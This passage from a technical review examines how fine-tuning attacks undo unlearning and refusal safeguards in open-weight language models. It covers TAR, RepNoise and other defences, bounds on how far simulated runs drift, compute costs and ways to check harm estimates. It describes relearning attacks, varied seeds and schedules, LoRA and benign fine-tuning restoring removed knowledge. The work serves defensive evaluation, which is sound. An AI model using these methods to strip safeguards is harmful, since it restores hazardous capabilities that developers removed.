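Their explanation is that unlearning mainly suppresses the phrasing that the forgotten answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", and affects the names themselves less. To test this, they gave an unlearned model the answer up to the name, and it produced the correct name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the phrasing, which then leads the model to produce the name.

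The pattern also appeared outside TOFU. Yoon and colleagues made a Llama model unlearn trivia about Harry Potter. Fine-tuning it on passages about him restored little of this knowledge, even though the passages contained the answers to five of the ten test questions. Fine-tuning it on trivia questions about other fictional worlds restored much more, sometimes to the level before unlearning.

Their evidence from WMDP is harder to interpret. They took sentences from a forgotten biochemistry paper, replaced the key terms with unrelated words, and found that training on the result almost fully restored the forgotten information after about 24 steps. But the altered sentences still named the enzyme the paper was about, so they shared some of its topic as well as its form. In a re-run of an earlier Harry Potter benchmark, training on Latin filler text restored the forgotten information about as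 well as training on relevant passages. The filler's similarity to the forgotten text was 0.18, close to the other datasets' scores but low in absolute terms. Perhaps that model's unlearning was so fragile that almost any training would have undone it.

A defender's simulated data should therefore include sentences similar in form to the forgotten ones but with unrelated content, which filtering candidate datasets by topic would miss. More generally, the defender could use the first-order formula for the rise in harm, computing one average gradient for each candidate dataset and simulating fine-tuning on those that oppose ∇L_harm most strongly. This also applies to image generators, where sentence form has no obvious equivalent. Yoon and colleagues found that gradient similarity tracked recovery across three unlearning methods, which supports this approach, though they didn't use gradient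 similarity to choose simulated data. However, the gradients describe only the start of a run, so a dataset that looks safe at θ could become risky later.

Yoon and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no simulation, which was to have GPT-4o rephrase the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rephrased questions, training on the similar-form data no longer restored any names. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less damage. The average score on the retained material was 0.31 instead of 0.16. This probably works because the model can no longer minimize the unlearning loss by suppressing one common phrase.

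### Different seeds, trainers and settings

Even when the data stays the same, small technical changes can overturn a result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and TAR on their creators' released models, using only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand.

A re-evaluation of RepNoise used the original code, data and settings, except that it shuffled the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. It ran each attack with five random seeds. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

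TAR had the same problem. The original paper reported that two attacks on its biology model failed completely and a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so a defence that usually works may offer little protection.

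Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks on both defences more reliable. For TAR, changing the learning-rate schedule also helped. Under some of the original attacks, TAR's gradients became enormous in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A different schedule avoided this, and the attacker's loss then fell smoothly. TAR's simulated attacks had apparently trained the model to disrupt runs that started in a particular way, but runs that started differently could still recover the knowledge.

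Results from fine-tuning on harmless data support this reading. TAR regained most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions after training only on its own retain set. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. For an earlier version of the TAR model, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format raised accuracy from about 25% to over 45% without any fine-tuning.

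LoRA also largely defeated TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but it accounted for only two of their original 28 test attacks and so hardly affected the average. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster than full fine-tuning did, but their LoRA runs used a learning rate 50 times higher, so the faster recovery may not be due to LoRA itself. Ordinary users often choose LoRA, so a defender can't treat it as a rare case.

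Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. Hossain and colleagues took the opposite approach in TamperBench, searching over settings for many models at once. Within their limit on lost ability, the highest StrongREJECT score that any attack achieved was above 0.74 for every one of the 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters. (These scores come from a different version of the grader and aren't directly comparable with those from the 72 runs.)

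Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model with different defences. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model defended with it scored only 0.18 on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Another defence, CRL, hardly changed the results of malicious fine-tuning but lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

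Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. They then tested whether better settings would help Booster and a version of TAR. They tuned each defence against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the data was harmful examples. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. After the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored 0.82 or higher.

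The defences in that test could therefore do well against roughly the attack they had been tuned for, but this was little evidence of how they would do against a stronger one. TamperBench tests refusals, however, so its figures may not carry over to unlearned knowledge.

The choice of optimiser mattered less in this search. When Hossain and colleagues allowed two optimisers besides AdamW, the strongest attacks still used AdamW. This is reassuring for someone estimating the worst case for refusals, but optimisers may still differ in their effect on a given model.

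### How far apart can two runs drift?

A simple bound shows why small differences between a simulated run and a real one might matter more over time. Suppose both runs start from θ and use plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The real run follows the gradient of L_FT and has weights θₜ after t steps, while the simulated run follows the gradient of a slightly different loss, L_sim, and has weights zₜ. The bound needs two assumptions:

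- At any given weights, the gradients of L_FT and L_sim differ by at most ρ. (Here ρ is a difference between gradients, not the radius of a ball.)
- The gradient of L_FT is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the weights by a distance s changes it by at most Ls. L is therefore a limit on curvature.

Let dₜ be the distance between θₜ and zₜ. One more step can increase it in two ways. The runs are at different points, so their gradients would differ by up to Ldₜ even if they used the same loss. They also use different losses, which adds up to ρ. Multiplying both by the learning rate gives

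dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL)dₜ + ηρ.

The runs start together, so d₀ = 0. Applying the inequality T times produces a geometric series:

d_T ≤ ηρ[1 + (1 + ηL) + … + (1 + ηL)^(T−1)] = (ρ/L)((1 + ηL)^T − 1).

For a short run, the bound on the separation is about ηρT, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps, but later it grows exponentially. If ηL is 0.01, the bound is 0.89ρ/L after 64 steps and about 21,000ρ/L after 1,000, which is more than 23,000 times larger for a run about 16 times longer. If the real run also continues after the simulation stops, each extra step adds at most η times the length of its gradient to the separation.

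This is a worst case and not a forecast. For the separation to reach the bound, the difference between the gradients has to push the runs apart in the same direction at every step, and the loss has to curve downwards as steeply as L allows in that direction. Suppose instead that the loss curves upwards with curvature h, and ηh is below 1. The separation then follows

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηh)dₜ + ηρ,

and never exceeds ρ/h, however long the runs last. With h equal to L, the limit is ρ/L, compared with 21,000ρ/L for the worst case after 1,000 steps. In a flat direction, differences that vary randomly from step to step mostly cancel, as they might if the runs differ only in the order of their data. The separation would then typically grow with the square root of T.

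Adam doesn't fit the derivation, because a tiny change in a gradient near zero can reverse a weight's update. But its step size is limited, so two runs can separate by only about 2ηT per weight, a limit that grows linearly with T.

The bound also limits the distance between weights rather than the difference in harm. The six defended Llama-3.1 models, for example, started from different weights and ended with almost equal harmfulness. To turn the bound into a limit on the error in L_harm, we would have to multiply it by the steepest slope of L_harm in the region, which would usually make it looser still. The bound therefore shows only that the assumptions about gradients and curvature are too weak to guarantee that a short simulation will keep working over a long run, not that the simulation will fail.

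### Is delay worth having?

Defenders can reply that an imperfect safeguard is still useful if it delays an attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, not permanent protection. Their method, TAR, simulated only 64 steps but held for about 500 in their repeated attacks. Qi and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that making attacks harder can be valuable. They compare such a limited claim to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

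However, those 15 minutes are valuable partly because someone may interrupt the burglar, whereas nobody is watching an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights. One successful attacker can also share the result with everyone else. The cost of an attack may also fall. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once a model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mainly a question of cost, and that the barriers are still very low. In the 72 runs, many of the defences didn't delay the attack much, since harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as it did without them.

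The reply is stronger for ordinary users, who mostly fine-tune briefly on harmless data and don't search for the most damaging settings. Qi and colleagues agree that protection against benign fine-tuning alone would be real progress, as long as developers say clearly that this is what they tested. ResAlign and ILU both gave substantial protection of this kind. The tuned version of Booster was useful against short training with a little harmful data but failed against a determined attacker.

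But benign data isn't always easy for unlearning to withstand, as the retests of RepNoise and TAR showed. If a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of questions in the same fixed format as the forgotten material, its data may be among the riskiest, even though the company doesn't intend to restore anything.

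## What does each method cost, and how should its estimates be checked?

A developer testing longer fine-tuning runs, more datasets and more settings soon runs out of compute. How much compute an approximation can save depends on whether the developer wants to score finished models or train one that resists fine-tuning.

### Counting the work

The table lists the compute each method needs for one estimate of harm after fine-tuning, measured in gradients on one batch of data. A fine-tuning step takes about as much compute as one such gradient. The table leaves out the gradients of L_harm(θ) and of the loss on retained data, which most defences also compute. T is the length of the full run, T_sim is the length of a simulated run, and k is the number of updates that share one displacement.

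| Method | Gradients | Hessian-vector products | Extra memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling | T + 1 | T | Weights from all T steps | Value and exact hypergradient |
| Proximal method | T_sim + 1 | One per solver pass (5 in ResAlign) | A few vectors the size of the model | Value at the simulated endpoint, approximate hypergradient |
| SAM | 2 | None | One such vector | Harm at one nearby point, approximate gradient of the local worst case |
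| Short simulation | T_sim + 1 | None | A second copy of the weights | Value at the simulated endpoint, first-order hypergradient |
| Reused displacement | 1 + T_sim/k | None | The displacement | Value that becomes outdated as θ changes, first-order hypergradient |
| Training-free score | None for FRAG | None for FRAG | The original model | Ranking only |

A Hessian-vector product costs a few gradients. One way to get it is to shift the weights slightly along the vector v in both directions and compare the gradients:

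Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε).

Ataee and Triantafillou use this formula, which requires two gradient computations, to estimate how sharply the loss curves around an unlearned model. Software can also differentiate the gradient directly, which avoids choosing ε. For either approach, it is reasonable to allow for three gradient computations per product.

At that rate, a 30-step run takes as much computation as 121 gradients with exact unrolling, 46 with the proximal method and 31 with the first-order shortcut. (The first solver pass multiplies the Hessian by zero, so a careful implementation could skip one of the five products.) However long the run, the proximal method needs at least a quarter of the computation of exact unrolling. It reduces memory use far more than computation. For a seven-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, storing the weights from 30 steps takes 420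 gigabytes, whereas the proximal method needs only a few extra vectors of 14 gigabytes each.

### Measured time and memory

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives the best side-by-side figures, in its comparison of PATCHER with other defences for language models. PATCHER reuses each simulated displacement for 1,000 updates.

| Training method | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
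|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 36 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| PATCHER, in parallel | 1.55 | 91 |

The number of gradients per update predicts several of these times quite well. Ordinary training computes one gradient per update and made 15,000 updates in one hour. Booster needs three gradients per update and took 3.32 hours. PATCHER needs two, plus 300 attack steps for every 1,000 updates, for an average of 2.3 gradients per update, and it took 2.25 hours.

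TAR appears to need less compute than Booster only because the researchers ran it for 250 updates instead of 15,000. Each TAR update took 36 seconds, about 150 times as long as an ordinary update, so 15,000 updates would have taken 150 hours.

The parallel version of PATCHER runs the attack and the defence on separate GPUs, so neither has to wait for the other. The 91 gigabytes of memory are the total across GPUs, and no single GPU needs much more than in the non-parallel version. However, the defence keeps updating the weights while each simulated attack runs, so the attack's starting weights are out of date by the time it finishes. PATCHER calculates the displacement by subtracting the current weights from the attacked ones, so the result also includes the reverse of the defence's updates during the attack. This didn't noticeably weaken the defence on AdvBench.

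ResAlign, by Li and colleagues, reportedly takes just under an hour on one A100 and uses about 56 gigabytes of memory. It makes 120 updates in that time, so each takes a little under 30 seconds. This is close to TAR's time per update, but the figures aren't really comparable because ResAlign trains an image generator and averages several short simulations per update, while the main PATCHER experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

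Training-free scores can also take a long time to compute. FRAG needs only 256 short passages and no gradients, but the full TRIAGE evaluation by Ataee and Triantafillou takes two to three hours on three A100s for a model with three to eight billion parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it takes nine to ten hours. The unlearning itself takes only 10 to 15 minutes.

Their settings explain why. On WMDP, they evaluate five collections of text, with three samples of 200 passages from each. At their batch sizes, that is about 750 gradients for the Fisher information and 3,000 for the curvature estimate. The relearning test in the same paper takes only about 63 fine-tuning steps per model, so here it is cheaper to run the fine-tuning than to compute the score that might predict it. (TRIAGE has another purpose, which is to find out whether unlearning also changed related knowledge that the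 model should keep.)

### Screening 20 models

Suppose a developer has 20 unlearned models and wants to test each under 12 fine-tuning configurations of 2,000 steps. Running every test takes 20 × 12 × 2,000 = 480,000 gradient steps. At the speed of ordinary training in the PATCHER comparison, these steps would take 32 hours in total for models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the time to generate and grade answers.

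The developer could instead screen each of the 240 pairs with a 30-step simulation and five Hessian-vector products. Each product counts as three gradients, so each pair takes 45 gradients and the whole screening takes 10,800. Full runs for the best three models add 3 × 12 × 2,000 = 72,000, for a total of 82,800 gradients, or about five and a half hours.

The products are used only to calculate the hypergradient, so a developer who only wants scores doesn't need them. Without them, the screening comes to 7,200 and the total to 79,200. Either way, the full runs make up most of the total, so reducing the screening further would save very little.

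It would be more useful to make the screening better. Thirty steps may be too few to reveal which models fail later. The developer could continue the best eight models to 300 steps and then the best three to 2,000, picking up each run where it stopped. The total is then

7,200 + 8 × 12 × 270 + 3 × 12 × 1,700 = 94,320,

still less than a fifth of the cost of testing everything. This works only if the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run. Many training programs lower it gradually to zero by the last step, and then the first 30 steps of a long run differ from a complete 30-step run.

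The developer can't tell whether the screening rejected a better model by running only the best three in full, so they should also run some randomly chosen rejected models in full. Running three of these would add 72,000 steps to the simple version with products, for a total of 154,800. That is nearly twice as many steps as before, but still less than a third of 480,000, and it lets the developer estimate how often the screening goes wrong.

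### Measuring recovery in real runs

To check an estimate, the developer needs a good measure of what real fine-tuning does. Harm measured at the end of a run doesn't distinguish a model that relearned immediately from one that relearned only in the last few steps. A recovery curve, plotted from tests at several points during the run, is a better measure.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, reduce this curve to one number. They made three-billion-parameter Llama models unlearn 400 questions from TOFU, then fine-tuned them on 40 of these questions for 64 steps. They measured the average probability of the forgotten answers after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Let p_i be the probability at test i, with p₀ the value before fine-tuning, and p_orig the value in the model before unlearning. The recovered fraction is

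y_i = (p_i − p₀) / (p_orig − p₀),

which is 0 if nothing has returned and 1 if everything has. The normalised area under the curve is

A = (1/7) Σ (y_i + y_(i+1)) / 2,  for i = 0, 1, …, 6.

A lower area means slower recovery. Tang and Khanna used the area to test a term added to the unlearning loss that pushes the model's internal states for forgotten text away from those for retained text. The added term lengthens training by 34% to 49%. When combined with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, it lowered the area for all three training seeds, and the average fell from 0.329 to 0.228.

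The formula gives every interval between tests the same weight, although the first interval lasts one step and the last lasts 32. This can change which model looks better. Suppose model A regains half of its lost knowledge at the first step and no more after that, while model B regains nothing for 16 steps and everything by step 32. If we join the test results with straight lines, equal weighting gives areas of 0.46 for A and 0.21 for B, so B looks much more resistant. Weighting each interval by its number of steps gives 0.50 for A and 0.63 for B, which reverses the order. Equal weighting suits a developer worried about brief fine-tuning, and weighting by steps suits one worried about a persistent attacker. The developer should choose the weighting before seeing the results, and publish the curves as well.

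The area also doesn't measure how much knowledge remained after unlearning. Plain NPO had an area of 0.068, far below SimNPO's. But in the paper's main experiments, which used separate training runs, NPO left the answers it was meant to remove with an average probability of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for SimNPO. A model can therefore have a nearly flat recovery curve because unlearning left much of the knowledge in place and fine-tuning added little to it.

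A low area also doesn't guarantee a usable model. When Tang and Khanna raised the weight on their new term from 0.3 to 1, their overall unlearning score improved slightly, from 0.766 to 0.785, but the area got worse, from 0.212 to 0.241. Answers to forgotten questions also became much less coherent. The average probability that they were clean text, as estimated by a gibberish classifier, fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

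### Comparing models at matched forgetting

Many papers report the rise in accuracy during fine-tuning, which depends on the model's starting accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* shows how much the starting accuracy can matter. Its method, MCU, directs unlearning towards the minor components of the model's representations. To test it, the researchers made models unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned them on 80% of the facts, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They chose the two parts to share as little information as possible, so that fine-tuning wouldn't teach the model the test answers.

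On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to the strongest baseline cut the rise in accuracy after fine-tuning from 17.0 to 5.7 percentage points. About half of this apparent improvement came from a higher starting point: the model with MCU rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, while the one without it rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. Because guessing gives 25% on these questions, a model at 20.2% can gain almost five points just by no longer avoiding the correct answers.

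To remove this problem, the researchers saved a checkpoint after every pass through the unlearning data, fine-tuned each one, and compared checkpoints with nearly the same starting accuracy.

| Questions | MCU | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No | 23.6 | 38.9 | 96 |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | 23.9 | 32.6 | 208 |
| Biology | No | 23.2 | 29.6 | 154 |
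| Biology | Yes | 22.8 | 25.4 | 231 |

MCU still did better, but its advantage, measured by the rise on cybersecurity questions, shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6. The checkpoints had almost the same loss on encyclopaedia text, so greater general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. But the MCU checkpoints needed more unlearning steps, more than twice as many for cybersecurity, so a comparison at equal training compute could give a different result.

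Matching need not take much compute, because the developer can measure the starting accuracy of every checkpoint and then fine-tune only the pair that matches. Matching also helps when testing predictors, because a score that only reflects starting accuracy will correlate with the rise in accuracy even if it carries no information about resistance.

### What a fixed budget can't show

Giving every model the same fine-tuning is another way to make a comparison fair. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP and an adaptive version of it regained 30, while the smallest gain among the other working methods was about 6.

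They tested only one attack strength. They acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and they claim only to rank the models at this budget. The ranking might also change at another budget, as it does for models A and B. After 16 steps, B seems completely resistant and A has regained half of its knowledge, but after 32 steps B is less resistant than A.

The test trained small LoRA matrices attached to the same parts of the model that unlearning had changed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who trains all the weights. To interpret a small rise in accuracy, the developer needs to know the model's starting accuracy and general ability.

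Running the same test at three fine-tuning lengths, such as 60, 300 and 2,000 steps, would be a modest improvement. The developer can get all three results from one long run by measuring harm at each of those points, provided the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run. Most of the extra work is then grading answers.

### Testing the estimates themselves

The real runs should use configurations that played no part in training the defence or tuning the approximation. Changing only the seed isn't enough, because that tests only whether a result repeats on the same data. With 12 configurations, the developer might set aside four that use different datasets, optimisers or training methods. Defences that looked strong in their original tests have failed after small changes of this kind.

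For choosing between models, the natural measure is the rank correlation between estimated and real harm. The developer should calculate it across the 20 models separately for each configuration, then average the results. Pooling all 240 pairs could be misleading, because a method could get a high correlation just by giving higher estimates for harmful data than for harmless data, even if it didn't rank the models correctly under any configuration.

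Rank correlations from only a few models are also very uncertain. Ataee and Triantafillou found a correlation of 0.65 with 11 models, for which the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.8, the interval would still run from about 0.55 to 0.92.

For a decision about release, the simplest measure is the average absolute difference between estimated and real L_harm(θ_FT). The average signed difference is also useful to report, because short simulations will often underestimate the harm from long runs. If the shortfall is about the same for every model, the developer can measure it on some configurations and add it to the estimates for others.

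The developer should compare these errors with those of two estimates that take very little compute. One assumes that harm stays at its level before fine-tuning, and the other assumes that every model regains the average amount. A method that takes much more compute but isn't more accurate than both is not worth using for this purpose.

For simulation methods, the developer can also compare the simulated displacement with the real one, using its length as well as its cosine. If c is the cosine and r is the length of the simulated displacement divided by that of the real one, then the squared error, as a fraction of the real displacement's squared length, is

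1 − 2rc + r².

Assuming that the weights don't move gives an error of 1, so a simulation is more accurate only if r is less than 2c. The long simulation that Kang and colleagues used in training had a cosine c of 0.195 and a length ratio r of 0.59 after ten passes, which gives an error of 1.12. It predicted the final weights less accurately than assuming no movement, yet training against it preserved most of the protection. A poor match in weight space is therefore a reason to doubt the estimated value of L_harm, but the simulation may still be useful for training.

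None of these measures tests the hypergradient. The developer can do that with two real runs. Choose a direction v of length 1, fine-tune once from θ + εv and once from θ − εv with the same seed and order of data, and measure harm at both endpoints. If x is the approximate hypergradient, then

[L_harm(endpoint from θ + εv) − L_harm(endpoint from θ − εv)] / (2ε) ≈ x · v.

For 2,000-step runs, this takes 4,000 gradient steps per direction, less than 1% of what the full set of tests takes in the screening example. The shift ε has to be large enough for the difference in harm to exceed numerical noise, but small enough for harm to change roughly in proportion to ε.

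The most informative directions to test are those of x and of g, the ordinary gradient at the simulated endpoint. If harm after real fine-tuning changes no faster along x than along g, the extra Hessian-vector products haven't given a better direction than the first-order shortcut, at least at that θ. A developer could repeat the test at a few points during training with much less compute than it would take to train a second model with the shortcut and attack both.
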